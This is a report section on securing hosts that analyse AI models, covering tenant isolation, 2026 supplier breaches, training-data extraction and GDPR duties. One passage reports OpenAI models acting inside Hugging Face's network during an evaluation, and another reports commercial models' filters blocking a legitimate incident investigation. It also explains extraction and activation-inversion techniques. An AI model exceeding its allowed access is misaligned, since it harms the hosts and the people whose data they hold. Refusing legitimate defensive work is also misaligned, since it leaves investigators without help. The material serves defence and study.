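| Lightweight virtual machine | Attacks through a shared kernel, because each job has its own | A slower start, some extra memory and more work to connect a GPU |
| Dedicated GPU | Leaks between jobs that use one GPU at the same time | Unused GPU capacity |
| GPU memory cleared between jobs | The next job reading what the last one left behind | Time to clear the memory and load the model again |
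| No outbound network | Sending weights out or downloading attack tools | The host has to install every library in advance |
| No access to the credential service | Using one captured job to control other systems | The host has to give each job its own short-lived key |
| Separate cloud account | Reaching other tenants' storage with stolen credentials | A second set of settings, monitoring and updates |

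The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls everything else on the machine. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a job that exploits a flaw in it can take over all of them. A job in a virtual machine would have to break that virtual machine's own kernel and then the much smaller program that separates the virtual machines, which is harder but still possible.

Blocking the network and the credential service takes little effort and would have prevented much of what Wiz did. The researchers needed an outbound connection to control their model's container from outside as they did, and they needed the credential service to obtain the machine's identity. These blocks also work against an attacker who uses an unknown flaw. They must cover every stage, including file conversion and software builds, because Wiz gained access to Hugging Face's shared store through the build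 stage.

GPUs need their own safeguards because the protections that isolate ordinary memory do not cover them. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm GPUs that let one program read data another had left in fast local memory. They used it to reconstruct a language model's answers. Clearing the memory between jobs prevents this only if the jobs run one at a time. *PAGE404* used a hidden channel to show that even separate partitions can leak when two tenants use a GPU at once. A host with valuable models should therefore assign whole GPUs and clear all their memory, including local memory, after each job.

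Giving a small model a whole GPU can waste memory. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues found this when they built a European version of NDIF on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs (*eDIF*, 2025). Models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 occupied an entire one, although its 124 million weights need only about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each. This server kept its models loaded all the time. If jobs take turns instead, a small model wastes GPU memory only while it is running.

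### One valuable tenant and sixty small ones

Suppose a host has one tenant with a 140-gigabyte model, whose theft would cost its owner $10 million, and sixty tenants with small models worth much less. Each tenant needs twenty hours of computing a month. The small models need one GPU each and the large one needs a server with eight, and each GPU costs $3 an hour.

Tenants should not all share the same machines, because an attacker could open a small account, perhaps for as little as the $1,000 a month reported for a seat on Silico, and get onto the same machines as a valuable model. The host should give the valuable model's owner a separate cloud account with its own storage, job scheduler and software package store. The host supplies its tools to that account as signed copies, and nothing in the account can write to the shared systems. Staff need a separate login to enter it.

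The owner can rent the separate server only when it is needed. Renting eight GPUs for twenty hours a month costs $480, while keeping them permanently would cost about $17,500 a month. If separation lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point a year, it saves the owner $100,000 a year on average. The on-demand server costs less than $6,000 a year, which leaves plenty of money for the staff time that a second account requires. A permanent server would cost about $210,000 a year, more than it saves.

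The small tenants can share a pool of GPUs. Together they need 1,200 GPU-hours a month, and four GPUs provide about 2,900, so jobs rarely wait. The pool costs about $8,800 a month, compared with $131,000 for sixty permanent GPUs. Each job gets a whole GPU and a new virtual machine, with no outbound network and no access to the credential service. Results leave through a separate program that checks their type and size. When the job ends, the host destroys the virtual machine and clears the GPU.

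If one of these tenants broke out of its virtual machine, it could reach at most three other running jobs, because the pool has only four GPUs. The stored models would remain encrypted, each with a different key, as long as the shared machines hold keys only for the jobs they are running. The attacker might wait for more jobs to arrive, so the host should regularly restart the machines from a clean copy of their software.

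A small tenant's model may become more valuable, so the host needs a rule for when to move it to a separate account. If that account costs $1,000 a month in computing and staff time, and again lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, the move pays for itself once a theft would cost the owner more than $1.2 million.

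## What breaches at AI suppliers show

Isolating tenants from each other does not protect against an intruder who logs in with the host's own credentials. People who think owners should keep their weights themselves argue that such intrusions happen often enough to make every host a serious extra target. A series of breaches at AI suppliers in the autumn of 2026 gives this argument some support, but less than the headlines suggest.

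The nearest documented parallel is the breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. Fireworks is not an analysis service, but it holds customers' datasets, access keys and model files and runs evaluation jobs for them, so an intruder there finds much the same things as at an analysis host.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that it was worth $17.5 billion in July 2026.

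On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read environment variables from customers' evaluation jobs. Environment variables are settings a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. The company said at first that it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

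By 9 November, Unit 42's investigators had found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights". That phrase could mean part of a finished model's file, which would be of limited use to a thief, or the whole file of a model still in training, which might work quite well. UNN, relaying a Bloomberg report, refers to "partially created" models, which fits the second meaning.

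By then there had been a second intrusion. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that it came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers breached the cloud company on 23 October. The next day they used it to reach the development machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this within the day, but Bloomberg's sources said the attackers had already gained access to tens of thousands of files.

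In the first intrusion, internal credentials gave access to several customers' secrets, and nobody at a host should have such access by default. In the second, the development machines gave the attackers a path to customer data that stricter separation would have blocked. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, notes that Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the company's internal credentials, so outsiders cannot tell whether physical security keys or credentials that expired sooner would have stopped the first attack.

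Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking that leaves the victim with the bill for the buyer's use. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The intruders reached datasets and weights, even though such criminals want keys more than weights and would struggle to resell a heart-ultrasound model. An owner therefore cannot assume that intruders will leave a specialised model alone.

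Fireworks found no effect on its inference service, which runs finished models for customers and by default keeps none of the data passing through. An analysis host cannot avoid keeping data, because it has to store activations long enough to study them.

### How the breach reached Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three Fireworks customers have described incidents that affected them. As David points out, their statements do not establish that a single intrusion caused all three.

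| Customer | What the intruder reached | When Fireworks told the customer | When the customer gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' licences and personal details | 9 October | 10 November, to US states |
| Notion | Conversations with its AI assistant | 2 November; full extent on 8 November | 9 November, to affected customers |
| Cursor | Records of AI coding sessions | No published date | 30 October, about a tampered extension; 13 November, about the link to Fireworks |

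Uber had kept its data in its own cloud, in a storage area it set up for Fireworks' work and its own security team oversaw. In a filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber said that alerts were switched on but never went off because the intruder used valid credentials. The intruder took images of driving licences along with names, addresses and dates of birth. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

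The theft happened on 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse and began to contain it. Uber heard about it on the 9th and cut the connection. If Fireworks had warned every customer on the 6th, Uber might have done so in time. An alarm based on the amount of data leaving might also have worked where an alarm for unknown users did not.

Even if an owner keeps its weights in its own storage, an intruder at an analysis company can use any standing credential that company has for the storage. The owner's monitoring may not flag the intrusion, because the access appears to come from a known supplier.

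Notion, which makes software for shared documents, sent data to Fireworks. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives the company's timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks warned Notion that attackers had reached a small dataset, which at first looked like synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had on the platform. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that the attackers had reached real conversations.

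The conversations came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and most did not identify the writer. But people had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into them. On 11 November, nine days after the first warning, Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it had found in the conversations.

Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, but does not explain in its notice why Fireworks had the transcripts. The missing control was a way to check, during the contract, that Fireworks was keeping this promise. Deleting the data on 3 November did not remove the copies the attackers had already made.

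At Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX owns, the damage spread further. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used for sharing data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the steps that followed:

1. The intruder used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few contained customers' or staff credentials that nobody had removed.
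2. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, where the intruder found old code, support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October the intruder used a stolen internal credential to replace an extension in Cursor's marketplace with a tampered copy. The copy tried to open a back door on users' computers.

The tampered extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor warned users on 30 October and, according to the Russian business site Инк, made its statement about the Fireworks key on 13 November.

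The key given to Fireworks could only read files, the restriction that security guides usually recommend. That restriction failed because the files contained other keys, so an owner should search its test data, logs and configuration files for credentials before sending them to a host. Some of the records were also a year old or more, and a deletion date would have removed most of them before anybody stole the key.

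### The host's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that began when an uploaded dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then took control of the machine, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to its own models, which had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation.

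The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. When it published its account, it was still checking whether the intruder had also accessed any customer or partner data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because a combination of signals stood out when language models sorted its security alerts. It then had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models' safety filters blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. A host that holds secret weights would be wise to have such a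 model ready.

The isolation of file processing failed. A machine that opens strangers' files should not have been able to reach credentials for the rest of the system. Wiz's researchers had used much the same weakness in another part of the platform in 2024. In mid-2024 Hugging Face had also warned that somebody might have accessed secrets stored in Spaces. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company responded with a key-management service and plans for more narrowly limited access tokens.

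After the July intrusion, Hugging Face also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower.

The involvement of OpenAI's models matters especially for analysis hosts, because a host that tests capable AI agents has to contain those agents as well as keep thieves out.

### Stored credentials as the main prize

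Fireworks was one of many victims that autumn. By early November, Wiz had counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had had security incidents since the start of October, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The list later grew to 15. Many of the attackers targeted environment variables, especially keys to AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the cases and had too little evidence to blame one group.

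Wiz also followed two stolen keys from one of the breaches. Somebody tested each key with a single query within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key was then used for a few dozen calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, it was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key was used again after a week, for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The calls cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices.

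A company that learns of a stolen AI key within a day or two can often revoke it before the thief runs up large charges. An owner whose storage key has leaked does not have that much time, because a thief can copy the model file within minutes. The deadlines that privacy law sets for some breach notices are too long to prevent this, so the owner has to rely on keys that expire automatically and limits on how much data can be transferred out.

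Braintrust, an evaluation platform, is closer in function to an analysis host than Fireworks is. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 hackers got into one of its cloud accounts and reached the AI keys that customers stored with it. Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May and wrote to customers the next day. It locked the account and asked customers to replace their keys. The missing control was again a limit on what one account could open, but the quick warning gave customers a fair chance to replace their keys before they were resold.

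iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* describes how an intruder got past the encryption on secrets that customers had stored with Railway, an application host. The intruder exploited an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' applications and took a credential meant only for that work. Another internal system also accepted the credential, which let the intruder copy Railway's source code. The code revealed a configuration mistake, which the intruder used to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' secrets. The intruder decrypted the secrets of up to about 100,000 workspaces before Railway removed the intruder's access on 21 October, a day after the attack began.

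Encryption helps much less when one machine at the host can decrypt every customer's secrets. If each Railway customer had held its own key outside Railway, the intruder would have had to request decryption from each customer's key service separately.

### Access to the owner's own cloud

Uber's experience was not unusual. Qubole sells software for processing and analysing large datasets, and customers give it access to their own cloud accounts, where the data is kept. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* reports that in October attackers took over two of Qubole's accounts and used them to enter the clouds of dozens of its customers. The attackers listed the files they could reach and downloaded them without much selection, taking millions from one customer alone.

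No attacker had to break into the customers' systems, because the customers had told their cloud provider to accept Qubole's accounts. Some had stopped using the service but never removed the permission. These permissions lacked an expiry date, one of the remedies RUSI lists for access persistence.

These attacks weaken the case for leaving weights in the owner's cloud if an analysis company can fetch them at any time, since the owner then gains little protection. The owner protects the weights much better by running the analysis software itself, on machines with no outside connection. An intruder at the analysis company could then reach the weights only by slipping malicious code into a software update, and that code would have no network connection to send them out.

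### Suppliers of suppliers

Model owners usually vet the host they sign a contract with, but the second Fireworks intrusion started at the company's cloud provider, which many customers had probably never considered.

In April 2026 attackers breached Context.ai, a small AI supplier whose tool was used by an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. They took over the employee's work account and used it to read customers' environment variables, as TechRadar's *We've identified a security incident* reports. Nobody had marked these variables as sensitive. Vercel would have protected its customers better by treating every variable as sensitive by default.

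That month, unauthorised users also gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. An earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, reportedly helped them. Being able to use a model is less valuable than having its weights, but the vendor's controls on who could use its access had still failed, and a leak at one supplier had apparently made another easier to enter.

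Each company in the chain adds to the risk. If the host's cloud provider adds an independent 2 per cent yearly risk to the earlier example, the total rises from about 6 per cent to 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 7.8 per cent. An owner should ask the host which other companies could expose the model if breached, including suppliers of development machines and staff tools. A supplier that stores only encrypted files and never holds the key adds much less risk.

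### Many customers behind one host

When many owners use one host, a single break-in can expose all their models. Suppose fifty owners work separately and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model each year. Together they lose an average of 2.5 models a year, and it is practically impossible for all fifty to lose theirs at once. Now suppose they all use one host, which has a 5 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes every model. The average is still 2.5 a year, but the owners lose no models in most years and all fifty in a year with a breach.

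A single owner has the same 5 per cent chance of losing its model in both cases, but storing many models together may raise that chance. If fifty models in one place attract ten times as many capable attackers as one model does, the host has to stop nine out of ten attacks that would succeed against a typical customer to keep the chance at 5 per cent. Separate accounts and keys for each tenant limit the damage from a breach.

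A host whose breach affects fifty customers may also be unable to compensate any of them. Zeabur, a hosting company that lists only seven employees, is closing at the end of December after breaches in August and October 2026. The October breach exposed 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million records of environment variables, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records*. Zeabur says that credentials stolen in August may have made the October attack possible, so its clean-up after the first breach was probably incomplete.

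A host may also struggle to find outside help after a breach. Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most of the 16 companies that Reuters surveyed for the article saw sharp rises in breaches that month. A host should sign a contract with investigators before it needs them.

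### Breaches at owners, and what nobody has counted

Supporters of uploading can reply that model owners get breached too. In November 2025 Wiz examined fifty leading private AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked working passwords, keys or other secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* adds that nearly half of Wiz's warnings went unanswered or never reached the right person. One company had left a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of some code, which exposed about 1,000 private models. The models were evidently on a host's servers, but the owner made the mistake. The host could have limited the damage only by restricting what a single token could open.

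Large owners also depend on suppliers, and a breach at one can expose user data even if the owner never uploads weights to an analysis host. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that a breach at Mixpanel, whose software it used to track how people use its products, had exposed details such as users' approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

None of these cases shows whether hosts or owners are safer. Wiz's list names 15 platforms with incidents but does not include the total number of similar platforms. The share that had an incident that autumn would be one in twenty if there are 300 platforms, but one in two hundred if there are 3,000. Wiz's study of owners looked at leaked keys rather than incidents, and a leaked key gives a thief an opportunity but does not prove that anyone used it.

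Breaches at hosts are also more likely to become public. Fireworks had to warn its customers, who had to warn their own customers, so reporters soon had several accounts to compare. A start-up that loses its own weights may not have to tell anyone, and may never discover the loss.

Fireworks and Railway also differ from analysis hosts in that they serve thousands of customers around the clock and have to stay connected to the internet. An analysis host with fifty customers could keep weights encrypted except during approved jobs and block outgoing traffic. It might be much more secure than they were, though a young company with a small security team might be less secure.

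The cases show that attackers break into suppliers of this general kind and reach customers' data, and at least once have reached customers' weights. An owner that keeps its own copy and uploads another therefore takes on a real additional risk. Whether uploading is riskier than keeping a research copy in-house depends on how well the owner would have guarded that copy. Settling the question in general would require following similar owners, some that upload and some that do not, and counting the thefts in each group, including those that victims discovered late or did not disclose.

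## What weights reveal about people and what privacy law then requires

A stolen model can harm people other than its owner. If the network memorised parts of its training records, anyone who copies the file may be able to extract them. In that case, European privacy law applies to the file itself and gives the host duties from the day the owner uploads it.

### How a model memorises its training data

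Training changes the weights so that the model predicts its training text better. Most of the improvement comes from general patterns, such as "breath" following "shortness of". No general pattern predicts a patient's telephone number, so the model can predict it better only by storing information specific to that number. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models disproportionately memorise unique, rare and unusually formatted text. Repetition adds to the risk, so a dialysis patient with a hundred similar notes is probably more exposed than a patient who came in once. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes an early demonstration in which attackers could extract people's names and addresses from GPT-2.

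*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes the usual test for extraction. The tester cuts a training text in two and gives the model the first part. If the model completes the rest word for word, the text counts as extracted. Many studies require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words.

A correct completion does not always mean that the model memorised the text, since thousands of notes contain the phrase "patient denies chest pain". *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a definition that allows for this, called counterfactual memorisation. It compares models that trained on a record x with models that did not:

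memorisation of x = average score on x after training with x − average score on x after training without x

If models trained on a patient's record predict the patient's diagnosis correctly 90 per cent of the time, and models trained without it do so 85 per cent of the time, memorisation accounts for only five percentage points. The rest of the accuracy comes from general medical knowledge. Training many versions of a model is expensive, so researchers often compare one model's results for patients in the training data with its results for patients outside it, or add artificial facts to the training data and test whether the model has memorised them.

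### What the weights add to an attack

Suppose a model has partly memorised a 50-token passage from a patient's note and gives each correct token a probability of 0.8. Most chat interfaces choose tokens partly at random, so the chance of reproducing the whole passage in one attempt is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. An outsider could send thousands of prompts without seeing the full passage. Someone with the weights can turn off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and get the passage on the first attempt.

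A tester who already has the passage can also run it through the model once and read the probability of every token. This reveals passages that the model has memorised too weakly to reproduce. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original reveals more. If the original gave each token a probability of 0.3 and the fine-tuned version gives 0.8, the passage was probably in the fine-tuning data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that attacks on fine-tuned models often assume access to the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The original is often a public model that a thief can download.

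The thief also works without the owner's filters, query limits or logs, and can retrain the model to reveal more of its training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning bypassed the safety training of commercial models and made them repeat training data. The paper's own attack uses the weights and, unlike many earlier ones, does not need a sample of the training data.

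The same advantages help an owner find out what its model has memorised, and an analysis host is well equipped to test for this.

### Tests on clinical models

Recent tests on medical models found less leakage than these methods might suggest. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) examined a model that predicts the next event in a patient's electronic health record, at three stages of its training. The researchers gave the model the start of a record and had it predict what followed. Its predictions improved when it was given more of the record, but were almost as good for patients it had never trained on, so the model was mostly applying medical knowledge. Prompts that matched only one patient's history did not make it disclose depression any more often than expected.

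The researchers then planted canaries, which are artificial facts, in the training data. They gave patients random labels, which nobody could infer from medical knowledge, and found that the model had weakly retained them across the group. In a hypothetical case where the labels are coin flips and the model guesses 52 per cent of 10,000 correctly, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the standard error is only half a percentage point. But the model's guess for any one patient still has a 48 per cent chance of being wrong. The researchers say the canary result does not directly show that the original model leaks clinical information, and they recommend testing longer training runs.

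A weaker kind of leak reveals only that a person's record was in the training data. This matters when being in the dataset is itself revealing, for example if every patient in it attended an HIV clinic. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and Yun (2025) used two methods to test Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. The first checks whether the model predicts a record unusually well. The second rewords the text, because a real attacker may not have the exact wording. They found limited but measurable leakage and called their results preliminary.

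Both kinds of test can miss what matters to a patient. Five tokens can be enough to link a name to a diagnosis, whereas a fifty-token passage of standard hospital phrasing counts as memorised text even though it identifies nobody. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore separates shared phrasing from text that reveals something about a patient, and counts a disclosed diagnosis even if the wording has changed. It also varies how much the attacker already knows. A hospital should do the same in its own tests, because a patient's colleague or relative may know enough to write a very effective prompt.

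### Hamburg's argument that a model holds no personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not store personal data. On this view, the GDPR does not apply to storing a model on a server, although the model's inputs and outputs may still contain personal data.

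HmbBfDI bases its main argument on how a model stores text. The model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights express how such fragments relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice had treated vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, which a fragment such as "ller" does not do. HmbBfDI also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn the weights back into the complete training data.

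HmbBfDI then argued that extraction takes too much effort to count as a means of identifying someone. The Court of Justice disregards means that are illegal or need disproportionate time, cost and labour. HmbBfDI conceded that attackers have sometimes made fine-tuned models reproduce training data. But it said such attacks require expertise, may break German criminal law, and need the original data to confirm that the output is real. The queries in one well-known attack cost only $200, but HmbBfDI replied that this figure left out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

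The argument from fragments would also apply to a hospital database, which identifies patients even though none of its bytes does so alone. The argument from effort is better, but it suits a chatbot trained on the public internet more than a hospital's model held by an analysis company, which already has the expertise and tools. Attackers can also manage without the original data to some extent. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* describes generating many texts and then using membership inference to discard those that the model probably did not memorise.

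### The European test of anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The EDPB asks regulators to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

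Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider every method that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. They must also consider the chance that the model leaks. A model designed to provide information about particular people in its training data, such as one that imitates an individual's voice, always fails the test.

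The test is harder to pass when the owner shares the model with outsiders. According to the EDPB, an internal model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. Uploading the model gives outsiders direct access to it. The EDPB also points out that measures affecting a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries without reducing direct extraction.

Passing an extraction test is not enough either, because it is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried, and even that evidence may be weak. Suppose a hospital trained its model on data from 40,000 patients, tests 3,000 of them at random and extracts nothing. If the attack worked on 0.1 per cent of all patients, the chance of missing every one would be about 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. The hospital therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the attack works on about 40 patients. It holds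 the training data and could test all 40,000, but someone may later invent a better attack.

Differential privacy, a training method that the EDPB mentions, offers a more general guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but more noise usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee applies to single records, so a patient with a hundred notes gets full protection only if the hospital treats all of them as one record.

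### Decisions since the opinion

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) no longer relies on its 2024 position. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, states that the EDPB's opinion replaces that position. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that the commissioner had already abandoned it at a Cologne court hearing in May 2025. Her account comes from two people who were present, since the official minutes do not record what he said.

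HmbBfDI has since applied the EDPB's opinion to LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's public administration. It judged the filters and instructions around the model sufficient because the tool is for internal use by a limited group. A model file uploaded to an analysis platform would not include such protections. HmbBfDI also accepted plans to train a police video-surveillance model on local footage. The developer said nobody could practically reconstruct the footage, partly because it made up a very small share of the training data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model entirely on its own patients' notes cannot claim that those notes are a small share of the fine-tuning data.

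The closest court rulings concern copyright, and whether weights can contain a copy of a work. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against the music generator Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that a work counts as copied if the parameters contain it in a form that technical means can make perceptible. The judgment was not final as of August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, an English judge held that the model's weights had never stored an infringing copy. But Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that Getty had not shown that the model memorised any of its pictures. The rulings therefore differ partly because the evidence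 differed, which fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach.

### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to follow a recent Court of Justice judgment, *EDPS v SRB*. The court had held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to reverse the codes. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor objected in February 2026 that the proposal went further than the judgment.

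The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the current definition and add an article on when pseudonymised data count as personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the campaign group noyb believes the new text would still narrow the law in practice. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and in July the lawmaker drafting it, Marina Kaljurand, opposed changing the definition. The existing law applies until the institutions agree.

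The change would probably not exempt many analysis hosts from the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, an organisation's processors are treated like the organisation itself, and the exception covers only independent recipients that cannot identify anyone. An analysis host is not independent of the hospital, and it has the means to identify people because its business is extracting information from models.

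### What the host owes the owner

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. A hospital that sends its model for analysis is the controller, and the host is usually its processor. The host becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as by keeping the hospital's activations to improve its tools for other customers. It would then need its own legal basis, and a stricter one for health data.

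Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the owner and the host. The contract must describe the data and the work, and limit the host to the owner's documented instructions. It must also bind the host's staff to confidentiality, give the owner a right to audit, and require the host to return or delete the data at the end. The host needs the owner's written permission to hire subprocessors, such as a cloud provider. This permission can be specific to each subprocessor or general, but if it is general, the host must announce changes so that the owner can object. The host must bind each subprocessor to the same duties and remains liable to the owner if a subprocessor fails to meet them.

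Article 32 requires both parties to provide security that matches the risk. It lists encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing but does not set a specific level of security. An enclave can help a host meet this duty, but the host still needs a processor contract.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a legal basis of its own. This can be a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or the Commission's standard contractual clauses, provided the parties check that local law allows the recipient to honour them. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, and the Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors. Viewing data from abroad also counts as a transfer. If an engineer in San Francisco opens a patient's prompt on a server in Frankfurt, the parties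 need a legal basis for the transfer, even if the hospital owns the server.

### A hospital uploads a model and its test prompts

Suppose a German hospital has fine-tuned a public language model on the notes of 40,000 patients. The model sometimes omits drug allergies from its summaries, and the hospital wants to know why. It plans to send an American analysis company the weights and 2,000 test prompts from real notes.

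| Asset | Does it contain personal data? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Possibly | Treat them as personal data unless tests and documents support a claim of anonymity |
| Test prompts | Yes, including health data | Invent the notes where possible; otherwise remove identifying details |
| The model's answers | Usually, if the prompts do | Delete them on the same date as the prompts |
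| Activations | Yes, if the prompts do | Keep them beside the model, under the same restrictions |
| Probes and features | Occasionally | Check whether any of them respond to a single patient |
| The final report | Only if it quotes or describes patients | Use invented examples |
| Access logs | Yes, about staff | Keep them long enough to investigate a breach |

The prompts are a more certain problem than the weights, since nobody has to extract the personal data from them. Removing names may not be enough, because a note about a 34-year-old woman with a very rare disease, admitted on 3 March, could still identify her. If the allergy problem also appears with invented notes, the hospital does not need to send real ones, and the GDPR requires it to use no more personal data than the work needs. HmbBfDI pressed Hamburg's administration to store LLMoin's prompts and answers only after technical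 errors or with specific consent. A host should likewise store no prompts or answers by default, and the hospital should check this, because Notion's transcripts leaked from Fireworks despite a contract against retention.

Activations stored with text labels, as in Goodfire's pipeline, can be traced directly to the prompt. Removing the labels would not help much, because the host also has the weights. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The host could therefore try every token in the vocabulary in the first position until the activation matched, then do the same for each later position. A 400-token note would take at most 51 million trials with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. This would take about an hour at the 14,000 tokens a second that Goodfire reached. The method needs fairly exact recordings, and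 heavy compression could defeat it.

Before the upload, the hospital should assess the risks to patients in writing, as Article 35 requires for high-risk processing, and test the model for memorisation on its own machines. If the test extracts patients' details, the hospital can retrain the model on cleaner notes before uploading it. The hospital also needs a lawful basis for sharing health data and must check whether German rules on medical confidentiality add conditions. The contract should specify the company's cloud provider, any outside AI service its software agents use, and who can view the data from the United States.

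A patient may later ask the hospital to erase her data. The host can delete her prompt and its activations, but not her data's influence on the weights. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) says that current technology cannot remove training data's influence from a model. The hospital might have to retrain the model without her notes, unless it can show that the model is anonymous or that the law allows it to keep the data.

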